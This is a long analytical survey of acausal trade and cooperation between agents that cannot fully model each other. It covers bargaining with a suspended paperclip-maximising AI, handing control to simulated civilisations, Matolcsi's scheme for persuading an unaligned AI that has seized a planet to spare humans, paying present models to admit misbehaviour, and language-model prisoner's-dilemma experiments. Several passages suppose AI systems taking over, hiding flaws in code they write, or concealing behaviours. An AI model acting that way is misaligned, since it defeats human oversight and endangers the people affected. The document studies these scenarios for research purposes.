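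He describes how such a builder might create an agent with whatever goal happens to result, say making paperclips, and keep it suspended unless it produces the code for a second agent. The second agent must demonstrably spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If the first agent refuses, the builder stores it and tries another. The paperclip agent still gets something for its help, but it must provide the code before either agent is released, so the builder never has to predict whether it will keep its side of the bargain later.

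The argument is persuasive only if a builder that can check a promise can also specify good values and produce an agent that has them. How hard it is to specify what the successor must do in return depends on what the builder wants. A builder that wants staples, or wants the successor to keep away from one planet, can describe this without a theory of what is good. Soares's comparison with the whole problem of specifying human values overstates the difficulty of such modest requests.

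But a modest promise may be almost as hard to verify as an ambitious one. To be sure that a successor will never touch one planet, the builder has to rule out every way that another part of the successor's code, or an agent the successor builds later, might override the promise. The Löbian obstacle makes this kind of general guarantee difficult to obtain. It is no easier to obtain if the successor keeps away because of a bargain than if its code forbids it to approach. Soares seems right on this point, since a builder that can check the bargain can also check the prohibition.

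A builder that can recognise the right kind of agent may still be unable to make one, just as it is easy to check a factorisation by multiplying two large primes but can be extremely hard to find them. Perhaps one randomly produced agent in a trillion would give the builder half of everything unconditionally. Agents willing to give something in exchange for their release could be far more common, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to trade if it understands that it will otherwise be deleted. A builder that could read agents well but had little control over their goals might therefore find a trading partner long before it found an agent that would give unconditionally. Soares's suspended agent could do the searching, but the builder would then have to check code written by an agent with a strong incentive to hide a flaw in it.

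People who build neural networks are in the opposite position. It is easier for them to give a successor a tendency to keep its side of a trade than to establish that it will, as the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* illustrate. They would do better to shape the successor's goals than to bargain with it.

### Handing control to a simulated civilisation

In 2018 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind FairBot, proposed a different arrangement, in which the builder tests how its successor would treat others and asks for nothing in return. He asked which AI systems would make good successors to humanity even if people had failed to give them human values. He counted a successor as good if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want and a 10% chance of extinction.

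In his example, which he calls implausible, the builder simulates an Earth and runs evolution on it, restarting as often as necessary, until a civilisation appears that is slightly less mature than the builder's own. The builder then shows the inhabitants the real world and gives them control of it. Since they run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than the builder's civilisation, they could soon overtake it. They would also be better placed to build AI safely, because they could keep up with its thinking.

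If every civilisation did this, they would in effect exchange worlds, and all of them would avoid the 10% risk of extinction. But some would accept a new world without giving up their own. Christiano therefore proposes testing the simulated civilisation first and releasing it only if it would do the same in the builder's place.

The value of handing over control depends heavily on the test. Suppose half of all civilisations are willing to hand over control. If the willing civilisations keep their own worlds and take the gamble, they end up with 45% of all worlds. If they hand over to whichever civilisation they simulated, half of their worlds go to unwilling ones, leaving them with 25%. With a perfect test, they end up with 50%. Handing over without a test beats the gamble only if more than 90% of civilisations are willing.

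The builder might not have to simulate a whole civilisation to find out. It could watch individuals and groups make the most relevant decisions. Christiano suggests that one could predict what the modern world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people. If only one civilisation in ten is willing, the builder needs about ten attempts to find one.

This plan avoids two of the difficulties that Soares raises. The agents under test are no more intelligent than the builder and don't know they are being tested, so they have less chance to plan a deception. The builder also doesn't rely on them to pay it back. Its reward, if there is one, is that distant builders give control to civilisations like its own, so the acausal trade is with those builders. Christiano adds an argument for causal decision theorists. A civilisation deciding whether to release a simulated one can't be sure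 that it isn't itself in a simulation, where showing that it is willing to release others would cause its own release. This argument depends on how accurately the simulators can judge intentions, and on whether a civilisation can appear willing and then defect.

### What the discussion of the plan found

Commenters on Christiano's proposal soon reached the problem that FairBot was designed to solve. The builder shouldn't release a civilisation that would hand control to just anyone, because that amounts to doing the same itself. It wants a civilisation that checks whether its own successor checks, and so on. Christiano suggested a rule called scheme X, under which the builder releases the simulated people with a probability equal to its estimate of the chance that they would run scheme X. Another commenter objected that this definition refers to itself and would need further machinery to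 become a definite statement.

The circularity causes a practical problem too. Let x be the probability that the builder releases the civilisation, and suppose the civilisation would treat others by the same rule. Scheme X then requires only that x = x, which is true if everybody releases everybody and equally true if nobody ever releases anyone. The ε-grounded FairBot offers a way out. If each civilisation releases the other unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise follows scheme X, then

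x = ε + (1 − ε)x,

and the only solution is x = 1.

A second objection was that a perfectly simulated civilisation has less computing power than its simulator, and the shortfall grows if it simulates another. If each civilisation can spare a tenth of its computing power to simulate the next, the fifth has only a ten-thousandth of what the first has. Exact simulation can therefore pass control only to smaller civilisations, and a builder that wants to judge its equals has to predict them without simulating them perfectly.

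Christiano replied that the builder can show the simulated people a plausible result and see how they react, without running their simulations for them. Simulating a person who believes she has seen a large computation, he argued, takes little more computing than simulating her brain. The builder could repeat this with every result they might get, and could recruit some of the simulated people to explain how the others make decisions. His critic thought the builder would still be extrapolating to a situation it had never observed, which would require an understanding of alien societies. That understanding might be as hard to acquire as the ability to give an AI the right goals. Neither convinced the other. They disagreed largely about whether a society's behaviour in one decisive moment can be inferred from many small experiments, and nobody has evidence on that.

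The critic also suggested picturing the whole system as a graph. Each possible civilisation is a point, with arrows to the civilisations it might hand control to and a probability on each arrow. Other arrows lead to final outcomes, such as extinction or an AI with the right goals. Control moves along the arrows at random, like the imaginary web surfer who follows links in PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. Each civilisation has to decide where its arrows point so that control is likely to end in a good outcome, though it knows little about the other civilisations.

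One answer is a clique of civilisations that mostly pass control to each other. Enough of its members must have some chance of succeeding on their own, and outsiders must be able to recognise a member without simulating it in detail. Suppose each member reaches a good outcome itself with probability g, reaches a bad outcome or loses control to an outsider with probability l, and otherwise passes control to another member. If losing control to an outsider always ends badly, the chance of a good ending is g/(g + l). With g at 30% and l at 10%, that chance is 75%, compared with 30% for a member acting alone.

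This clique is looser than CliqueBot's, since its members needn't share any code, but it depends on a sign of membership that others can trust. If a civilisation could display the sign and then act differently, Duclaux and colleagues' result about programs that look alike would apply, and the sign would be worthless. A simulated civilisation would find the sign harder to fake if it didn't know which sign its simulator was looking for. The commenter who proposed the clique doubted that it was the best strategy.

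### Checking later

Soares's builder has to understand the successor before releasing it. In David Matolcsi's proposal, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), someone else does the checking later. Suppose that some civilisations build AI that does what they want, while others lose control of theirs. The civilisations that succeed eventually have enormous resources and superintelligent advisers. They can use a small part of these resources to simulate societies on the verge of building AI and watch what the AI does when it takes over.

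The survivors look for an AI that leaves the people in the simulation unharmed and alters its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them. It has to do this before it is intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that passes gets ten real planets to use as it likes, within some moral limits, while one that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over a real planet can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. Suppose it assigns probability p to being in one. If it spares the people, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated, so it should spare them when 10p > 1 − p, or when p is above one in eleven. Once it has altered its code to commit to sparing them, it will do so even if it later discovers that it isn't in a simulation.

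Matolcsi replies to several of Soares's arguments, though not directly to the one about sensitivity. His scheme avoids that argument by relying on the AI's uncertainty about where it is instead of on a builder's prediction. The people who released the real AI may have understood nothing about it, and nobody ever examines it, but it behaves well because it might be one of the AIs that somebody is examining. This uncertainty can also persuade an AI that follows causal decision theory.

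Matolcsi also asks for much less than Soares's builder did. He wants the AI to leave people on Earth alone and protect them from other catastrophes. He thinks the AI could predict well enough what the simulators would approve of, so no human has to write the terms into its code. But the AI has to bind itself and every successor it will ever have, so it now faces the builder's difficulty of guaranteeing a promise. Matolcsi acknowledges this and would let the AI take as long as it needs.

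Only one side of this trade meets the known-partner restriction. The survivors trade only with AIs whose code and behaviour they have examined in full, but the AI has to accept an offer from simulators it has never seen and couldn't inspect. If the AI also insisted on trading only with known partners, it would refuse, and the scheme wouldn't protect the people on its planet.

### Would the survivors pay enough?

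Commenters argued at length about whether the survivors would keep their side of the deal. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, pointed out that nothing people do today can bind their descendants. He compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child vowing to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well honour a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. Dai wasn't convinced, because people who value every additional planet equally would mind losing one just as much however many they had. Another commenter thought that an AI unsure whether the survivors would keep their side could assume a 50% chance and still find the deal worthwhile.

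Another objection is that an AI that has won can also run simulations. It could simulate young AIs that lose nothing by pursuing their own goals, which would have given its earlier self little reason to expect that any simulator was human. If humanity had only a small chance p of winning, the AI can put far more resources into this than the human survivors can. The commenter who raised this objection expected something like an ordinary settlement between unequal rivals, with humanity getting a share of roughly p no matter how many simulations anyone runs. Matolcsi thinks the AI would find it hard to outbid people who would give far more than one planet to save the Earth. Another participant guessed that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources would be enough to keep people alive.

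Soares accepted that survivors could in principle give something in return, but doubted that they would have enough. A 20% estimate of humanity's chance of success may reflect uncertainty about the facts, so it doesn't imply that a fifth of the possible worlds that branch off from ours will succeed. If success would take 75 independent coin tosses all landing the right way, only about one such world in 4 × 10²² survives. Its inhabitants could give up everything and barely secure one star for all the worlds that failed. Worlds that branched off from ours much earlier might succeed more often, but they have many more failures to rescue and less reason to care about ours. Matolcsi replied that the future is much less fixed than this, since illnesses and scandals can change who works on the problem and how well. He also saw no reason to count only worlds that branch off now, because any civilisation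 similar enough to have the same idea could take part.

They also disagreed about which AIs the survivors would be trading with. Soares argued that the survivors couldn't know which AIs had taken over elsewhere, so they would waste most of their offers on AIs that never existed. Matolcsi changed his mind while the two were settling the terms of a bet on this, arguing that the survivors could look for real species about to lose control of an AI and use those as their sample. Soares also conceded that an AI should be willing to accept the offer if the simulations were convincing, with some qualifications about how its goals compared with those of the simulated AIs.

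He still thought that the number of simulations made no difference to an AI that cares about the world outside them. Such an AI would ask how much the survivors would give it in total, however they divided it up. Matolcsi agrees that this is true of an ideal reasoner, but he would run many simulations anyway in case the first AI to take over reasons less well. He lists other ways the plan could fail. The AI might consider too many possible simulators to care about any one of them, or it might ignore the idea altogether. An AI in a hurry to take over might also kill many people first. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year's delay in expanding puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, so ten planets might be far too few to offer.

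### Deals with present AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also discussed making deals with AI systems that already exist or soon will, for instance by paying a model to admit that it has been misbehaving. This is ordinary trade, because the two sides can exchange messages and the developer can check what it is paying for. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, and in some cases offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model accepted such offers more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid out the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objections on to Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work. A model also has good reason to doubt any offer, since developers routinely deceive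 models in tests. Lukas Finnveden and two colleagues have proposed that developers attach a special tag to genuine offers and never use it in a deception. The law professor Peter Salib proposes giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts.

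## What is lost by leaving out partners one cannot model?

Restricting trade to known partners leaves a trader with its copies, its successors and programs whose code it has written down, which are a small part of everyone it might trade with. How much the trader loses depends on how much the excluded partners would have offered, and on whether the remaining partners offer less once they too have fewer partners.

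### Agents in separate rooms

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong described acausal trade with a model of N separate rooms. The agent in each room exists with some probability and has its own utility function. It can act only in its own room, where it may give up some of its own utility to make something that agents in other rooms want. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want.

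Armstrong leaves out cases with infinitely many rooms and what he calls pre-existence deals, in which agents keep to terms they would have accepted before knowing who they would be. Such deals might lead every agent to serve one joint utility function, even when this benefits agents with nothing to offer in return.

In his simplest case, each of two agents can help the other, losing almost nothing at first but steadily more as it gives more. An agent that has already given x units of utility loses x of its own per unit for the next bit it gives. If both agents certainly exist, each should give 1 unit, because beyond that it would lose more than it gets back from the other's matching help. Giving 1 unit loses an agent ½ in total, so each gains ½.

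If each agent thinks the other exists only with probability q, a unit given brings back only q units on average, so each agent gives only q units. It loses q²/2 by giving, expects to receive q × q, and so gains q²/2. If q is one half, the gain is ⅛, a quarter of the gain when the partner is certain to exist. Armstrong calls this the double decrease, because the partner is less likely to exist and gives less if it does. Doubts about the partner's motives or about whether the two would agree on terms have the same effect.

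Armstrong also suggested a patch that would stop a particular agent from trading acausally. He had vaguely supposed that all agents might turn themselves into acausal traders, but the patch led him to expect fewer. Since this kind of trade depends only on expectations, he joked that he might have put tariffs on the whole network. One reply was that the effect would be small, because there is little such trade at present and everyone would eventually work out the facts anyway. But a trader who deals only with partners whose source code and motives it knows, and expects similar agents to do the same, should expect something like a tariff even on trade with those partners.

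### How the gains depend on the size of the network

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Each agent makes a gift of size x at a private cost of x²/2, and every one of its n partners gains bx from that gift. Such a gift might be a society that is good by many different standards at once. Each agent also receives gifts from its n partners, so its surplus is

nbx − x²/2.

This is largest when x = nb, which leaves a surplus of (nb)²/2. With b = 0.1, the results are:

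| Partners (n) | Size of each gift | Received | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

An agent that loses half its partners loses three quarters of its surplus. If the agents in the smaller network went on making gifts of size 1, each would receive 0.5 and give up 0.5, gaining nothing from the trade, so they make smaller gifts.

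The loss is this steep only because a single gift benefits every partner. If an agent has to help each partner separately, and helping one makes it neither harder nor easier to help the others, the trades are independent. Armstrong finds that the total gain is then proportional to the number of partners, so losing half of them halves the gain.

The loss can be smaller still if each agent can make only one gift, to one partner, and picks the partner who would gain most. Suppose each partner's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The largest gain averages 9.1 among ten partners and 8.3 among five, so halving the network reduces it by only about 8%. With a single partner, the average is 5. Halving the network matters more if nearly all the value lies in rare matches. If one partner in a hundred would gain enormously, the chance of having at least one such partner is 9.6% in a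 network of ten and 4.9% in a network of five.

### The argument for cooperating across a large universe

A trader who leaves out partners it cannot model may be leaving out a vast number of civilisations, since the universe probably extends far beyond what anyone on Earth can observe. Caspar Oesterheld's case for ECL in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a variant of Hofstadter's letter, in which each of twenty people who think alike either gives every other participant $2 or keeps $5. They get $38 each if all of them give and $5 each if none do.

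Oesterheld argues that distant civilisations are in the same position. Some of them reason alike but want different things, and each can sometimes greatly advance the others' goals while barely setting back its own.

He imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering is left. It can reduce suffering a bit more, which is worth 1 to it, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Elsewhere, an art lover's world already has plenty of interesting things but a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each does better by serving the other's goal.

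Suppose n agents all make the same choice. Each can produce an amount A for itself, or an amount B for each of k others picked at random from the group. If they all help others, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from any one of the n helpers, so it expects n × (k/n) × B = kB. Helping is therefore better when kB is greater than A.

The condition does not depend on the size of the group or the number of defectors outside it. But this assumes that helpers can direct their help to members. If only a share s of the beneficiaries are members, the condition becomes skB > A. In the example of suffering and art, with one beneficiary per gift, s has to exceed only 1%. A trader can therefore gain even if it is wrong about most of its beneficiaries when helping others is a hundred times as productive as helping itself, but not when it is only slightly more productive.

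Acausal trade does not require two agents to help each other. An agent may have reason to help someone who can never help it, because agents that can help it but get nothing from it in return face the same kind of decision. For example, one agent might benefit a second, the second a third, and the third the first. If trade were restricted to known partners, each agent in this ring would have to know the source code and motives of both the agent it helps and the agent it relies on for help. If each of the three links independently has a 50% chance of meeting that standard, the whole ring has a 12.5% chance.

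Knowing too much about the other participants can even prevent this kind of cooperation. In another of Oesterheld's variants, a participant hands her reply to a postal worker who predicts people's answers almost perfectly, and he tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice is then no longer evidence about theirs, so an evidential decision theorist who cares only about money switches to defecting. She would also defect if he had told her that everyone else would cooperate. Since he tells all the participants his predictions, nearly all of them defect.

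Once an evidential trader has run a partner's code and seen its choice, her own choice tells her nothing more about it, unless the partner's choice depends on hers, as FairBot's does. Oesterheld proposes that she commit to cooperating before she learns the partner's predicted choice, as an updateless agent would. Without that commitment, restricting trade to partners she can model could exclude those whose choices she can still learn about from her own, and admit some whose choices she already knows.

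### Treutlein's bargaining model

Oesterheld's calculation treats all the agents as interchangeable. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, drops this assumption and models ECL as bargaining under incomplete information, in which no player knows for certain what the others want or can do. Each player is a universe containing one civilisation. Chance gives it a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances, and all players start with the same probabilities for the possible types. A player then learns its own type and revises its beliefs about the others. Let p(t′|t) be the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player being of type t′, and let g(t′→t) be the utility that a player of type t′ produces for type t. With n players, type t expects

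g(t→t) + (n − 1) × the sum over all types t′ of p(t′|t) · g(t′→t).

The first term is what the player does for itself, and the rest is what it expects from everyone else. Adding up these contributions makes sense for someone who wants to maximize total welfare, but not for someone who cares about average welfare across all universes.

When n is large, the first term hardly matters, since a player's actions in its own universe are a tiny part of what happens everywhere. But its choice is also evidence of what other players of its type will do. A compromise therefore benefits type t if the expected gain from other types' help exceeds the expected loss from players of type t doing less for their own goals. Both amounts depend on the player's beliefs. If the player is certain that everyone shares its values, no trade is possible. If it gives no probability to some other type, that type cannot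 benefit it.

Doubts about how others reason enter the calculation in the same way. Treutlein shows that, with enough players, the total number of defectors does not matter, but how they are divided among the types does. Suppose a player thinks that half of the others share its values, and that 90% of those reason as it does but only 10% of the rest do. Nine in ten of the players whose choices are linked to its own then share its values, so it should bargain as if the other type made up 10% of the population.

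The players still need terms for the trade. Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. In one of his examples, adapted from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. A unit spent on Alice's goals is always worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, and y units spent on them in either world are worth √(2y) to him. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives her 11.3 and him 3.85. Bob gains even though he gives away more than he receives, because the first units spent on his goals in Alice's world are worth so much to him.

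Treutlein then calculates how the gains shrink as players become less confident that other types exist. He assumes two types with equal resources, each assigning the same probability to the other's existence. In one version, utility grows with the square root of resources. In the other, which he takes from Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", it grows with their logarithm, so returns diminish much faster. His formulas give the following gains over no deal, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic version.

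| Probability given to the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

The square-root column shows Armstrong's double decrease. At 10%, players with square-root returns spend 1.2% of their resources on the other type's goals, while those with logarithmic returns spend 10%. A player that already has nearly all it can use gives up little by helping a doubtful partner, so gains fall much more slowly with logarithmic returns.

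These are the gains if everyone settles on the same terms. An evidential theorist could expect to gain from any deal that leaves each type at least as well off as no deal, provided she believes the others will adopt it if she does. The model therefore permits many deals, much as Tennenholtz's theorem does for programs. Treutlein hopes that distant agents would converge on the Nash solution because it is simple and several different arguments lead to it. He also leaves open what happens if players start with different probabilities, which could reduce the gains further or undermine the analysis altogether.

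### What the restriction leaves of this trade

Almost no acausal trade with distant civilisations meets the known-partner restriction, because nobody on Earth has their source code. Treutlein suspects that only superhuman AI systems could trade by simulating each other, whereas people might manage evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). If he is right, the restriction would rule out the only form of this trade that people could take part in.

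Exact copies of an agent would still qualify as partners, but copies that share all of its values have nothing to trade with it. At most they can coordinate, for example by dividing up a search. The ideal partner reasons as the agent does but has different goals, so the staple agent would be a good partner for the paperclip agent.

A trader could still weight possible programs by their probability, but any one complete program is very unlikely to match a real agent. Treutlein's types avoid this problem by grouping all agents who want the same things in the same circumstances, whatever their code. A quarter of all civilisations could belong to one type even if no single program had more than a tiny chance of existing.

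Suppose a trader gives a 25% probability to the other type but can model only one in a thousand of its members. It treats the rest as if they would never trade, while still expecting everyone with its own values to choose as it does. It therefore acts as if the probability of the other type were only about 0.03%. Its gain from trade drops from 30% to about 0.02% with logarithmic returns, and from 5.4% to less than 0.00001% with square-root returns.

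### Why the loss may still be small

All these figures assume that a trader who admits strangers can benefit them. Armstrong points out that the trader only imagines its partners, and that its guesses about them may be badly biased. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are so fragile that omitting a small part of them could ruin everything. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. If other civilisations' values are as fragile, a well-meant gift from a stranger might be worthless to them.

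Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile than this, since even endless repetitive happiness would be much better than a world full of suffering. He adds that a trader doesn't have to satisfy any particular species, only values that many agents hold. A gift that misses one civilisation's values will suit another's if those values lie close together, but a near miss may benefit nobody if they form small clusters with wide gaps between them. There is little evidence to settle which is true, because people have only studied values found on Earth.

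Oesterheld also answers the objection that no one could ever be sure enough of another value system to spend resources on it. An agent doesn't know how common its own values are either, and since people on Earth already disagree widely, it has no reason to assume they are especially common. This is a good reply to someone who would give no weight to other values. But as Oesterheld acknowledges, an agent usually knows how to serve its own goals much better than anyone else's. If only one in ten of its attempts to help others benefits anyone, a successful attempt has to produce more than ten times as much value as the agent would get by spending the same resources on its own goals.

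A trader cannot help some agents, however well it understands them. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics. He also imagines civilisations of brilliant mathematicians who value only new theorems and will find any interesting one before we do. More ordinary agents may care only about their own part of the universe, much as people give more readily to local charities. Trying to help any of these agents is wasted effort unless it also benefits someone else, so a trader loses little by leaving them out.

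An agent may also do better to spend its resources on its own goals. The paperclip and staple agents could trade because each found the other's product ten times easier to make. In Oesterheld's version, a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples each have a hundred tons of steel, and a ton makes equal amounts of either product. Any steel they spend on each other's product is lost to their own, so trade gains them nothing. If production also becomes more efficient with scale, splitting the steel leaves both worse off. Oesterheld expects exact conflicts like this to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals can be met together.

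Many agents may not trade at all. Causal decision theorists won't, some designers may deliberately build agents that refuse, and others may insist on a different division of the gains. Armstrong thinks a lot of trade could still happen, because the number of possible agents may be absurdly high.

Treutlein shows that a group of players can sometimes do better by abandoning the general compromise and dealing only with each other, for instance when someone outside the group takes much and contributes little. But the known-partner restriction selects partners for being easy to model, so it can still admit partners who contribute nothing.

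The earlier illustration of shared gifts can show which quantities matter most. Suppose a trader has k known partners and could also include N strangers who would make gifts of the same size. Let h be the probability that a given stranger exists, trades and wants what the gift provides. Each stranger then counts as h of a partner, and the restriction costs the trader a fraction

1 − (k / (k + hN))²

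of its surplus.

| Strangers' combined weight (hN) | Surplus lost through the restriction |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the known partners | 17% |
| Equal to the known partners | 75% |
| Nine times the known partners | 99% |

Fifty strangers who each have a one in ten chance of being suitable are therefore worth as much as five known partners. With five known partners and a million possible strangers, the restriction removes 99% of the surplus if h is about one in 22,000, and 17% if h is one in two million. The loss would be smaller if each gift could benefit only one partner, and it also depends on how quickly returns diminish at home. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for distant civilisations, and that work may be slow to come. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on ECL lists several later papers but says the subject is not currently a priority for the group.

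## Can a partial description stand in for the source code?

A trader that cannot get a partner's complete source code may still know something about the partner, such as how similar the two are or which rules the partner follows. Several proposals try to base cooperation on such knowledge.

### Seeing only how alike two programs are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) changes the program game so that neither program can read the other. Two players each submit a policy, a rule that chooses a move based on a single number. The number measures how different the two policies are, usually with some random error. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that the same code base produced them both.

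In one of the paper's examples, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. Alice and Bob each choose a threshold, and each one's policy cooperates if the difference it measures is no higher than its threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, with a separate error for each policy. If both choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. The table shows what happens if Alice stays at 1 and Bob chooses a lower threshold.

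| Bob's threshold | Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

If Bob lowers his threshold, he can defect more often, but he also looks different, and Alice then defects half as often as he does. He loses more from her defections than he gains from his own. But with the standard payoffs, where cooperating gives the other player only 2, the gain and the loss cancel exactly for any threshold between 0.5 and 1, so mutual cooperation is only barely an equilibrium.

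The distribution of the error also matters. If it is a bell curve and the payoffs are standard, the two thresholds must be equal and no higher than the most likely error. In that case, even exact copies cooperate at most half the time. Mutual defection is an equilibrium under any error distribution.

The main theorem matches Tennenholtz's result for programs that read each other in full. With the right measure of difference, the same range of outcomes can arise in equilibrium, and the measure needs only two values. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with a measure that equals 0 if both players submitted exactly the policies the deal calls for, and 1 otherwise. The policies carry out the deal on a 0 and punish on a 1. This is of limited help to a trader, because somebody still has to examine both policies to produce the number, and the measure already contains the terms of the deal.

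A second theorem covers more natural measures in symmetric games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two players' moves, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma. The measure must treat the players alike, be lowest for copies, and reveal little when it is high. Both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both of them, because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. The trade in paperclips and staples qualifies if we call the two moves "help" and "keep". Similarity would then settle how to divide the gains, which full access to code leaves open. It wouldn't settle the division between traders with unequal resources.

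Oesterheld and colleagues also tried to teach neural networks such policies. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating requires learning a complicated function. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1, and mutual defection gave each −5. Two networks took turns adjusting to each other. When they started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting, and none of the 26 runs found a cooperative equilibrium. The researchers then added a first stage that trained each network to do well against copies of itself and randomly generated opponents. After this, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8.

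The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but unlearned some of that cooperation when they faced each other. The researchers also warn that a network that has learned to tell copies from random opponents may not be prepared to tell a cooperator from an opponent that has learned to exploit it.

### When somebody else supplies the score

Distant traders have no mediator to measure their similarity, so each would have to estimate it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent should do with such an estimate and what language models actually do with one. Let b be the probability that the other player would switch moves if the agent did. With the standard payoffs, an agent that abandons mutual defection gets 2b instead of 1, and an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gets b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b instead of 2. In both cases, switching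 and staying give equal payoffs at b = 1/2. Above that value, full cooperation is the only equilibrium. This threshold matches the 75% accuracy that an agent needed in a predictor with the same payoffs, because such a predictor cooperates with 75% of cooperators and 25% of defectors, a difference of one half.

The researchers gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar they were to the other player. When the prompt left out similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time. As the score rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated at 100%.

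The source of the score had little effect on many of the models. In a further test, the researchers told five models that the score compared sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence of how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

Models also rated their similarity generously when they judged it themselves. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers agreed so rarely that a score based on agreement led them to defect almost every time. When they read each other's answers and reasoning instead, they rated each other as highly similar and cooperated much more. An acausal trader has to make this kind of judgement without seeing any of its partner's answers, and it would lose whatever it gave away if it judged wrongly.

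### A small program that both agents consult

Two large agents that can't model each other may still both be able to model something much smaller. A reply to the online post *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* suggests that agents P and Q, instead of modeling each other as in the usual picture, could both model a simple adjudicator R. Each agent would give R some influence over its own actions. R would then choose as a logical decision theorist would, knowing that its output will guide both P and Q. No one, including R, would need to know P or Q in detail.

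For the paperclip and staple agents, R could be a short program that takes a description of the two kinds of agent and works out what each should do. It would output "help" for both, wherever it ran. R can't favour the agent it is running in, because then the two runs would give different answers. Supporters call R a contract and compare it to a law or a social norm, which controls only a narrow part of a person's behaviour.

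Each agent has to know R and expect the other to know and obey it. The agents must find the same contract independently, because they have no contact. Supporters hope that every thorough reasoner will think of simple programs, and they suggest giving a little influence to many candidate contracts instead of relying on one. An agent that picks the wrong contract will help a partner that is following a different one or none.

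It is harder to know whether the partner will obey. A sceptic asked how anyone could tell that a huge, complicated agent would follow the contract instead of taking the benefits and ignoring it. A defender answered that the agents should give R its influence in advance and let R work out how many others have probably done the same. R could, for example, tell its followers to contribute only if it expects enough of them. The sceptic found this too abstract to be useful.

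The sceptic has a point, because obeying R is itself a choice. If R outputs "help" and the staple agent obeys, the paperclip agent gets ten paperclips by obeying too and eleven by ignoring R. This is the original dilemma again, with "obey" and "ignore" as the moves. The contract works only if the agents' decisions to obey it are somehow connected. The contract does make the modelling problem much smaller, since a trader has to establish only whether R controls its partner's actions. But this is the part of the code where a mistake does an agent the most harm, as Duclaux and colleagues found with programs that look the same and make different moves.

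### Asking what most traders would accept

Critch, who adapted Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, thinks people pay too much attention to trades between two particular partners. He argues that an agent should try to work out which norms a whole population of acausal traders would accept, and follow those. He calls this subject acausal normalcy.

Part of his case concerns cost. Instead of simulating each other, two civilisations could each write down an argument about the other, which takes far less computing. He points to Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem with a proof only six lines long. Let x be the statement that every member of a group keeps some norm. Suppose each member keeps the norm if it can prove that a proof of x would make x true. Then they all keep it:

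1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), because if x is true, so is "if x has a proof, then x".
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), because anyone with a proof of x can extend it using line 1.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, because this is the rule the members follow.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

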